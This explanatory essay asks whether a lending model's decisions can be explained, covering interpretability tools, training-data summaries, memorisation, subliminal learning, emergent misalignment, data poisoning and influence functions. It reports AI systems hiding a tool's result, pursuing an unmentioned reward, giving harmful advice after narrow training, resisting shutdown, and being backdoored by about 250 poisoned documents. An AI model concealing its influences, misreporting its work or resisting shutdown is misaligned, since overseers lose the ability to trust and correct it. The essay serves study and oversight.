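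It is also unclear how a model produces the weights it reports. It could be examining its own computation, or it could have stored a fact during training, such as "missed payments matter a lot here", that shapes both its choices and its reports. The difference matters to the applicant only if the model's reports and choices disagree. This could happen if later training changed the choices but not the stored fact, because the model would then keep reporting criteria it no longer uses.

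### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers have to look inside the model to find out what happened between the input and the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic sold at the time, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

Like other networks, Haiku contains neurons, units that each calculate one number and pass it on. Many respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model that imitates the neurons using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and researchers can often label one by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they draw an attribution graph, in which each point is a feature and each arrow shows how strongly one feature influenced another. They remove the weak connections and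 group related features by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. The researchers test it by changing the activity inside Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

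They also asked Haiku for 36 + 59. The graph showed two paths running side by side:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines "near 36" with "near 60" and arrives at "the sum is near 92".
- The other path deals only with the last digits. A feature that works like an entry in a memorised table combines 6 with 9 and gives "the sum ends in 5".

Haiku answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, Haiku described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this conversation contained the same features and the same two paths as before.

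Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition separately from learning to add. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learns to add through adjustments to its parameters that reduce its errors. Haiku's explanation is a good justification of the answer, since anyone who follows it will get 95, but it misdescribes the steps Haiku took. A language model that refuses a loan could likewise give a sound affordability calculation that had no part in the refusal.

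The researchers also found the 6-and-9 feature active in other contexts, including academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its 36th volume in 1995, and the model can predict this year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When they replaced the 6-and-9 feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone relying on a made-up account of the model's steps would be unlikely to predict this change.

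Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from that quarter, and even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did. Where the replacement model fails to match the original, the graph includes an "error" point that nobody can interpret.

The graphs also don't explain the model's attention, the part of the network that moves information from one place in a text to another. A graph shows what information arrived but not why attention moved it there. In one of the published examples, about opposites, a crucial step took place in the attention, and the method could not show it. This is a serious gap for a loan application. Attention has to carry the missed payment from the middle of the form to the point where the model writes its recommendation, and an applicant may want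 to know why it carried that fact and not the ten years of punctual payments beside it.

### More than one correct diagram

Even if a graph passes every test, other graphs might pass too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found several algorithms that fit the same network. It also found that a single circuit, a small part of the network that produces some behaviour, can have several interpretations.

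Some disagreements about how to label part of a network are harmless. Suppose the part outputs 1 if an applicant has a bankruptcy or a court judgment, and 0 otherwise. One researcher says it detects a bad record, which means either of the two. Another says it detects a clean record, which means neither, and reads 0 as "yes". Both researchers still classify every applicant the same way.

The refusal is harder to explain when two separate circuits can each produce it. A researcher who finds one may report it as the reason, and a colleague who finds the other may do the same. If either researcher switches off the circuit they found, the network may still refuse the applicant because the other circuit takes over. The question "Which part of the network refused me?" then has no single answer, much as neither the bankruptcy nor the judgment was *the* reason for refusing someone who had both.

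The paper suggests that researchers could accept this and require only that an explanation predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. That standard would suit most refused applicants. "The model would have accepted you without the missed payment" is a claim about outputs, so its truth doesn't depend on which circuit the researchers prefer. The standard would suit an auditor less well, because one account of a network may contain a quantity that tracks ethnicity while another equally good account does not. Choosing the neater account wouldn't show whether the network discriminates. The auditor would learn more by comparing the network's decisions about different people.

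### Neurons that people can read

Replacement models add a layer of approximation, and in 2026 several groups argued that researchers may not need them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits directly through the original neurons. They found that describing a computation with neurons takes as few active parts as describing it with learned features.

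In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on where one draws the line between one job and two.

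Two studies in November supported the general picture. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron helps to produce the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, which is a single job because the output is the same. At Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

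Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on a small share of its neurons, though that share can still be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models and counted the neurons that remained. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needs 21.5% of its neurons to keep the rise in error within 2.9%, while the smallest needs 37.9%. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needs about 286,000 for each piece of text, compared with about 14,000 for the smallest.

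Describing each of those 286,000 neurons in ten words would take nearly three million words for one piece of text. An explanation of a refusal could be much shorter, because it needs only the neurons that made the difference between "refuse" and "accept", whereas inneratom-ai counted those needed to preserve the model's predictions in general. Someone would still have to find those neurons and show that the rest didn't matter. Readable parts make this work easier, but they don't make the explanation short.

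### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach skips the parts and asks for a description of the whole state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models as a pair. The first takes the list of numbers inside a third model, at one point in a text, and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. The better the rebuilt numbers match the originals, the higher the reward for the first model, so it learns to write descriptions that contain as much of the information as possible. The researchers measure success like this:

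fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt numbers) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 means the description didn't help rebuild the numbers, and 1 means it was enough to rebuild them exactly. The finished pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one case, the researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different figure. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before the tool replied and had used its own figure, and attribution graphs supported this. A lender would want to know about such behaviour, because a system meant to base its recommendation on a credit check could likewise settle on an answer first and ignore the result.

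Another experiment tested whether the descriptions identify causes of Claude's answers. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number, but the instructions also showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to Claude's internal activity. After this change, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit to a description of a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

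The descriptions contain many invented details. When the model processes a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description might name a book or a king that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than specific claims, and that claims were also more likely to be right if they recurred at several points in the text. They could check this only for claims about the text itself. An applicant would care about claims about what the model "believed", but nobody can look that up, so the error rate for those claims is unknown.

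When an early version of Claude answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions showed a fixation on the idea that the user was a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. In a separate test, automated investigators with access to these descriptions could work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing the training data that caused the problem. Internal evidence can therefore sometimes reveal how training affected a model when the data are unavailable.

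Anthropic now concentrates on uses of this kind. Lindsey wrote on 3 December 2026 that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, but has shifted towards research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Because written reasoning may become less informative, Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The tools are still improving. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present a better way to read out the concepts a model uses at intermediate steps in *Circuits Updates*, though they describe their results as preliminary. But two of the teams best placed to explain fully how a large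 model works no longer make that their priority, and a lender is unlikely to succeed where they have not.

### What an applicant could get today

The stated reasoning is useful to an applicant if the lender treats it as a list of things to test. Suppose the model's stated reasons for recommending refusal are a missed payment and a short time in the current job. The lender runs the application 20 times and gets 18 refusals. Without the missed payment it gets 2 refusals, and with a longer time in the job it still gets 18. The letter can then say: "Our system recommended refusal in 18 of 20 runs. With no missed payment, it did so in 2." The letter should leave out the time in the job, even though the model's explanation included it.

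The lender also has to test for influences the model did not mention. In the hint and hiring experiments, some influences were missing from the written reasoning, so a lender that checks only the stated reasons will confirm some of them but miss the note from the branch manager. It can test for other influences by removing such notes, changing the name on the application and rewording the covering letter. A lender that pastes the model's explanation into its letter to the applicant without testing it has no grounds for saying that the explanation describes the principles "actually applied", the standard that the Court of Justice set in the Austrian case.

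Attribution graphs and text descriptions need access to the numbers inside the model. A lender that rents a model over the internet usually gets only the model's text output, and the applicant gets even less. A lender that runs a model with public parameters is in a better position, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their code and trained versions for several such models. It would still need specialists, and they would produce an uncertain account that the applicant could not check.

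These tools are more useful to an auditor investigating discrimination. The text descriptions can reveal unstated traits that a model has inferred about a person, such as gender or occupation. Repeated mentions of an applicant's likely ethnicity show at most that the model has inferred it, perhaps from a postcode. The auditor can then suppress that information inside the model, rerun the same applications and count how many refusals become approvals.

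## Why a training set can rarely be summarised in full

An auditor can run that test without seeing the training data. But the argument against faithful explanations starts from the data, with the claim that no short description of a large training set captures everything it contributed to the parameters. This is false for some models and probably true for others. It also depends on what we count as a description. Suppose the lender trained its model on 200,000 past loans. It could offer any of these:

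- *Documentation of sources* records where the data came from, such as "all personal loans from our 40 branches, 2012 to 2022".
- *Statistics of contents* describe the records in bulk. For example, 6% of the borrowers defaulted and their average income was 38,000.
- A *sufficient summary* loses nothing about the data that could alter the trained model's decisions. Someone who had only this summary and the lender's training software could produce a model that treats every applicant in the same way.

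Legal disclosure templates, which come up later, mostly concern sources. Documentation and statistics can both be accurate without being anywhere near sufficient.

### When 77 numbers are enough

Least squares is an old method of fitting a formula like the lender's. It chooses the parameters that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Put the features in a table X, with one row per loan and an extra column of ones for the constant (the intercept), and put the outcomes in a list y. The best parameters are then:

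b = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The loans enter this calculation only through XᵀX and Xᵀy. With ten features and an intercept, XᵀX contains 66 different numbers: the number of loans, the total of each feature, the total of each feature's squares, and the total of each pair of features multiplied together. Xᵀy adds 11 more, which are the total of the outcomes and the total of each feature multiplied by the outcome. The calculation needs only these 77 numbers, whether the lender has 500 loans or 5 million.

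With one feature and an intercept, five numbers are enough, so we can check the claim by hand. Here are two small sets of past borrowers:

| | Missed payments of those who repaid | Missed payments of those who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Set B | 1 and 1 | 1 and 3 |

Each set contains four borrowers who missed six payments in total, and the squares of their individual counts add up to 12. In each set, two borrowers repaid, and those two had missed two payments between them. Least squares therefore fits the same line to both sets, with an estimated chance of repayment of 1 minus 1/3 for each missed payment. The lender could swap one set for the other without changing any applicant's estimate.

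This isn't true of a nearest-neighbour model. Suppose the model estimates the chance that an applicant with two missed payments will repay by averaging the outcomes of all the borrowers tied for closest. In set A, three borrowers missed exactly two payments and one of them repaid, so the estimate is one third. In set B, all four borrowers are one missed payment away from the applicant and two of them repaid, so the estimate is one half. The lender can discard a record only if that would never change a decision, perhaps because records with the same outcome surround it. With ten features, few records are surrounded like this, so a sufficient summary is almost the whole dataset.

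A model can be easy to read even when its training data has no short summary. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces a one-line formula with one parameter per feature and an intercept. But its measure of error passes each borrower's features through a curve, and in general no fixed list of totals can replace the individual values. If the lender records incomes to the nearest euro, it may need almost every record to fit the formula again.

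Training data is even harder to summarise for a neural network. The effect of a loan on each training step depends on the parameters at that moment, and those depend on the loans that came before. Nobody knows of a short sufficient summary for deep networks in general. The trained parameters are a sufficient summary in a trivial sense, since the data can affect later decisions only through them. Least squares with ten features has 11 parameters, fewer than the 77 numbers needed to fit it. A large network has billions, and they don't describe the loans in a way a person could read.

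### What a theorem from the 1930s rules out

Statisticians call a set of numbers calculated from a sample "sufficient" if it keeps all the sample's information about the quantities they want to estimate. For example, if incomes follow a bell curve, the number of people sampled, the sum of their incomes and the sum of their squared incomes are sufficient for estimating the curve's centre and width.

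In the mid-1930s, Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman independently worked out when such a summary can stay the same size as the sample grows. In plain words, the Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem states that this happens only for a special class of distributions, the exponential families. Their probabilities have this form:

p(x | θ) = h(x) × exp( η₁(θ)T₁(x) + … + η_k(θ)T_k(x) − A(θ) )

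Here x is one observation and θ stands for the unknown quantities. We multiply the probabilities of independent observations, so their exponents add up. To estimate θ, we need only the total of each T from the data, which is k numbers however large the sample is. The bell curve belongs to this class, with x and x² as its two Ts. The Cauchy distribution, which has a similar-looking curve but far more extreme values, is outside the class, and a sufficient summary of a Cauchy sample has to keep essentially every value.

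The theorem requires that the range of possible values not depend on θ. If incomes were spread evenly between zero and an unknown maximum, the largest income in the sample would be sufficient, although these distributions do not form an exponential family. The theorem also requires the summary to vary smoothly with the data, because otherwise one very long number could encode the whole sample in its digits.

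The theorem does not rule out a short sufficient summary of a network's training data. It concerns what a statistician could infer about the source of the data, whereas we want to know what a particular training procedure uses from them. For example, if the errors in a lending formula follow a Cauchy distribution, the 77 totals lose a lot of information about the true formula, but they still determine exactly what least squares will produce, because least squares uses only those totals. A network's training might also ignore most of its data in some way that nobody has yet described.

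A summary of fixed size can also be enormous. If a model has 50 yes-or-no inputs, we can summarise its data sufficiently by counting the past borrowers with each combination of inputs and each outcome. The size of this summary is fixed, but it covers about 10¹⁵ combinations of inputs. The theorem therefore supports the idea that short sufficient summaries are rare, but for a network we need evidence about how much the details of its data affect its decisions.

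### Learning from a single example

Rare cases are one reason to expect that they do. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a definition of memorising that compares training with and without one example:

mem(i) = Pr[model trained on all the data gets example i right] − Pr[model trained without example i gets it right]

The value is near 0 if the model would correctly predict that a particular borrower repaid even without training on that borrower's record, and near 1 if it predicts this correctly only because it trained on that record.

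Suppose one of the lender's 200,000 borrowers is a harbour pilot who is paid once a year, and so looks like a bad risk for eleven months and then repays in full. If such pilots make up about 1 in 200,000 of all applicants, the lender can expect to see more of them, and a model that learned from the first will do better on the next. If they are 1 in 50 million, learning from this case will almost certainly not help. The lender can't tell from a single example which is true. Feldman argues that a learner has to memorise both kinds of case to avoid missing the useful ones, and that when there are many rare types, the useful ones together make a significant difference to accuracy.

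Feldman calculated the added error for a standard pattern in which the second most common type is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. With 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their type. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. If a learner does fit them, a sufficient summary would have to preserve about 8,500 individual outcomes.

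Feldman also pointed to privacy methods that prevent this kind of memorising by limiting the influence of any one record. In one earlier experiment, a model trained with such a method read photographed house numbers with 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for the same model without the protection. On the easier task of reading handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98%. Feldman's theory also explains why limiting memorisation can harm small groups more than large ones.

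The calculation assumes that a learner can't predict the outcome for a type it has never seen. This may be wrong for many loans. If income and missed payments predict repayment equally well for pilots and everyone else, the model doesn't need to memorise the pilot. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of the work that followed, says it is unclear how far such theories extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation may also help a model handle new cases by combining rare features it has memorised.

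### How much a model can store

A model's size limits how much it can memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated this limit by training small language models on random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens (the units of text a language model processes), each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Such a sequence takes 704 bits to write down. Because it has no pattern, a model can predict it only by storing it. If the trained model helps a computer compress the sequence to 304 bits, the model must hold 400 bits about it. As Morris and colleagues added sequences, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

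They mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or roughly 0.002 bits per token. Most of the detail in the data must therefore have left no separate trace, and a summary of what the model retained could be far shorter than the data. But at the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang assume, 29 billion bits would still take about seven years to read, day and night.

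The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is also uncertain. The models trained on random text had at most about 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with 8 billion is an extrapolation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits for earlier estimates. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement with random labels and got about 0.8. For adapters (small sets of extra parameters that developers add to a finished model), *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per parameter in one case, but treats its estimates as lower bounds.

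Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise individual passages until they reach capacity, then increasingly replace them with reusable patterns. The researchers predict that for most modern language models, a standard test could not show whether an average passage was in the training data. This is reassuring for average passages, but it doesn't settle whether a test could detect a harbour pilot's record, which is useful in training because it is unlike the others.

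### One person's record and another person's decision

A record can also change decisions about people who have nothing in common with the person it describes. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, trained small neural networks on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, which they used as a stand-in for creditworthiness. They trained one network on all the data and another on all but one record, that of a 39-year-old man who had left school after the 11th grade and worked in the service industry. Both networks started from the same random parameters, so only the missing record could explain any difference between them.

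The first network predicted with 87% confidence that a self-employed, college-educated woman of 51 was a high earner, but the second predicted that she was not. In all, 603 predictions changed, about 2% of the dataset. When Black and Fredrikson repeated the experiment with other records and other datasets, each removal changed the prediction for at least one other person.

Linear models were much steadier. On the census data, the few people affected were all close to the cut-off, where we would expect a small shift to matter. This fits how least squares works, since removing one person from thousands barely changes the 77 totals.

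The woman's result was fragile, and the man's record was one of many things that could change it. Black and Fredrikson also found that changing only the random starting parameters altered predictions on a similar scale. It would therefore be wrong to tell her that the network's decision was based on his record. But a sufficient summary has to reproduce fragile decisions too, so it can't leave his record out. Finding which records changed a given decision is a separate problem, which researchers approach with influence estimates.

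### Number lists that pass on a preference

Even someone who reads every training example may fail to see what a language model will learn from them. The best-known case is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment on subliminal learning. Researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. They then train a second copy of the same original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

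The effect is real but depends heavily on how the student is trained. To save money, developers often train a small adapter and leave the original parameters unchanged, a method called LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that medium-sized adapters passed on the preference best, and that training all the parameters made it disappear. The effect also depended on the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one case, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in training and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before any training.

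Feng and colleagues dispute part of this. When they tuned the training speed for each adapter size, students with the smallest adapters picked up the preference best. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose parameters could all change. Students with larger adapters also picked up the preference when the researchers penalised large changes to the parameters, and training on more lists strengthened the effect. The cause therefore seems broader than one training method. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) agrees that the original effect doesn't occur reliably for every preference, model and training choice, but finds a more dependable way to produce it.

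A summary of these lists' statistics would be accurate but useless. Documenting their source could help more. If the documentation recorded that the lists came from a model instructed to love cats, a reader would at least know what to test for, but "synthetic data generated by a language model" would be too vague. The signal may also be easier to detect in more realistic data. Feng and colleagues discuss a variant in which the teacher answers ordinary questions and a filter removes every visible reference to the preference. Follow-up work found subtle traces that people and language models could often spot by reading the answers.

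### The same code with a different request

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned, compared with none before this training.

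The researchers then repeated the training with the same code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. The broad effect did not appear. A summary that counted programming languages and security flaws would have been the same for both datasets. The datasets differed in what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

What a model learns from a training set also depends on the model. Betley and colleagues found the effect nearly absent in weaker models and present in about half of the answers from GPT-4.1. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traced the effect to a pattern of internal activity that existed before the extra training. Blocking this pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model with no extra training produced up to 45.4% misaligned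 answers. A description of the 6,000 tasks alone therefore can't fully explain the result, which also depends on what the model had learned earlier.

These experiments use extreme data, and the size of the effect depends on the questions asked. The persona paper notes that the original rate was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a wider set of 48. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) found that training a model to take one narrow political stance can give it a broader ideology. But it cites an objection that narrow datasets are an unrealistic stand-in for full training, where such data is mixed with much more ordinary material.

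Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used software to find 6,575 small datasets that look like ordinary training material but produce an unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Each contains about 150 questions and answers. Machine learning researchers who read a sample of 64 datasets correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary data have side effects, because the software selected for surprise. But Ye and colleagues also cite a case from a commercial product, in which Anthropic traced increased dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 to a dataset meant to teach business skills.

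### A few hundred documents among millions

A summary has to leave things out, and if it omits whatever makes up the smallest share of the data, as is natural, it can miss documents that change how a model behaves. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of documents designed to change the models' behaviour in specific circumstances. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

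Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. A summary listing every source that contributed at least 0.01% of the text would have omitted them in both cases. Such a summary would also have become less adequate as the dataset grew, because the documents' share fell while their effect stayed much the same.

These documents were designed to have an effect, so 250 ordinary documents would usually matter far less. In smaller experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar change. The result still means that a source's share of the training text cannot be used to measure its influence. For a lender that rents a language model, it also means that the model's supplier could describe more than 99.99% of the training text correctly and still miss the part that changed a decision.

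### Descriptions written by machines

Software can now write these descriptions. Developers often train language models on preference data, which are pairs of answers marked to show which one somebody preferred. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns such data into a list of readable principles, which might include "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty". Another model then tests the principles by using them to choose between answers. If its choices match the people's, the list has captured much of what the data contain. *From Weights to Words* (2026) starts from the trained preference model instead and aims to express its inferences in language that people can edit.

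A list that reproduces most of the choices can be very useful. It could reveal that loan officers consistently preferred assessments that treated self-employment as a risk, which nobody would notice by reading 50,000 pairs one at a time. But the list summarises only the choices people made, and a model trained on the same pairs may also learn something else, as the student did from the number lists.

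Language models are also better than people at predicting such side effects. A leading model was right 86% of the time on the 64 datasets that Ye and colleagues used to test researchers. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones, so it isn't clear that these predictions will keep improving on their own.

Other work predicts side effects by examining the model as well as the data. In the settings it tested, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found a regular relationship between how thoroughly a model learns a behaviour in one domain and how far that behaviour spreads to others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training began to predict some of the differences in its later answers. Surprising effects may therefore follow rules that researchers can discover, but a prediction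 that uses the model's internal activity relies on more than a summary of the data.

The lender can measure how much its description of the training data leaves out. It could generate 200,000 artificial loans that fit the description, train a second network on them, and compare the two networks' decisions on real applications. Even two networks trained on the same loans can disagree if they start from different random parameters. Suppose such pairs disagree on 2% of applicants, while the network trained on artificial loans disagrees with the original on 9%. The description has then left out details that affect the decisions for a substantial number of applicants.

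## Tracing one output back to training examples

The lender could try to name the few loans that led to this one refusal instead of describing all 200,000. Researchers call this training-data attribution, and they define a loan's influence as the difference between the applicant's score and what it would have been if that loan had been missing from the training data. Black and Fredrikson measured such differences directly by training a second network without one man's record. Ranking every loan this way would require training 200,000 more networks, so most research tries to estimate influence without retraining.

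### The influence function

The best-known way to estimate a training example's effect comes from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They work out how the trained model would change if one example counted very slightly more, then use the result to estimate the effect of removing that example.

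Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average error as small as possible. Let n be the number of examples, L(zᵢ, θ) the error on example i, and θ̂ the parameters that training finds. If we give one example z a small extra weight ε, training instead minimises:

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the lowest point, the slope with respect to every parameter, written ∇, is zero:

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

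When ε changes, the parameters have to move to keep the slope at zero. To find how fast they move, we differentiate with respect to ε and then set ε to 0:

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Every example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing one means setting ε to −1/n. If f is the output we care about, such as an applicant's score, then:

change in f when z is removed ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

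- *∇L(z, θ̂)* is the example's own pull on the parameters. It is usually large if the model fits the example badly and close to zero if the model fits it well.
- *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average error curves around θ̂. Koh and Liang interpret this term as the resistance of the other examples. If many loans hold a parameter in place, losing one of them hardly moves it.
- *∇f(θ̂)* is how strongly this output depends on each parameter. A loan may have shifted a parameter that makes no difference to this applicant.

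We can check the formula on a model that ignores all features and predicts the same chance of default for everyone. Suppose 40 of 100 old loans defaulted (label 1) and 60 did not (label 0). The prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean label, 0.40. If we remove one defaulted loan, the mean becomes 39/99, or 0.3939, a change of −0.0061.

For the formula, let the error be ½(θ − y)², where y is the label. The slope for a default is 0.40 − 1 = −0.6. The curvature H is 1, and the output is θ itself, so ∇f is also 1. The formula gives −0.6/100 = −0.006. This differs slightly from the true value because the formula divides by all 100 loans instead of the remaining 99.

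We estimate the effect of removing several examples by adding up their separate effects, which is less accurate. Without ten of the defaults, the mean is 30/90, or 0.333, but the formula gives 0.34. Koh and Liang also adapt the method to correcting a record instead of removing it. If one "default" was really a repayment, removing the wrong label changes the prediction by −0.006 and adding the right one changes it by −0.004. The total of −0.01 is exact, since the mean of the corrected labels is 0.39.

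An influential training example can make a prediction worse, even if it resembles the new case. Koh and Liang trained a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found training images of 7s that made it less confident that a new 7 was a 7. Comparing the images pixel by pixel did not reveal this effect.

### Why deep networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the error has a single lowest point, like a smooth bowl, and that training reaches it. The error of a deep network has many low points, and developers often stop training before it reaches any of them. The slope is then not zero, and the error may curve downwards in some directions, so we can no longer use H⁻¹ to work out where training would end up. Removing a loan might also send training towards a different low point, which a calculation around the old one cannot predict. For a network with 10 million parameters, software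 also has to approximate H, because it has 10¹⁴ entries.

Koh and Liang tested their own predictions by training a logistic regression model on 55,000 images of digits, removing each of the 500 most influential images in turn, and retraining. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. They also reported agreement for a small neural network, but there they continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again, which makes training less likely to reach a different solution.

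Later evidence was less favourable. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that for neural networks these estimates are a poor guide to what would happen if the model were retrained without an example. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), earlier work by Bae and others showed that the usual calculations can instead estimate, roughly, how the trained model would respond to a change in an example's weight if it had to stay close to its present state. This can be useful, but it does not justify a lender telling an applicant, "Without this loan in the training data, you would have been accepted."

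Grosse and colleagues nevertheless made the method work on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the largest model it had been used on before had 300 million. In one case, they traced an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts mainly shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. One of them was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

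The Hal scene is a very plausible source for the answer, which is a reason to be careful. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the substitute quantity, not against retraining. They could search only part of the pre-training text, and they left out fine-tuning, although the assistant had been fine-tuned. They also found that a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

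### Differentiating through the training run

A newer approach follows the steps of training instead of assuming that training reached a minimum. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) starts from the final output and works backwards through every adjustment training made to the parameters, adding up how much the output depends on each example's weight. This gives the exact rate at which the output changes with each weight for that training run. The method keeps the starting parameters and the order of the examples fixed, so that only the data can make a difference.

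Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random groups of examples, retraining, and comparing the predicted errors with the actual ones. They measured agreement with the linear datamodeling score, a rank correlation. A score of 1 means the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 is no better than chance. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On a language model with 2 billion parameters, it scored 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. Some of this gap may come from the test, which fixes the randomness in training, whereas the older methods were designed to predict an average over many training runs. MAGIC was also less accurate with more data removed, much as our formula was for ten defaults.

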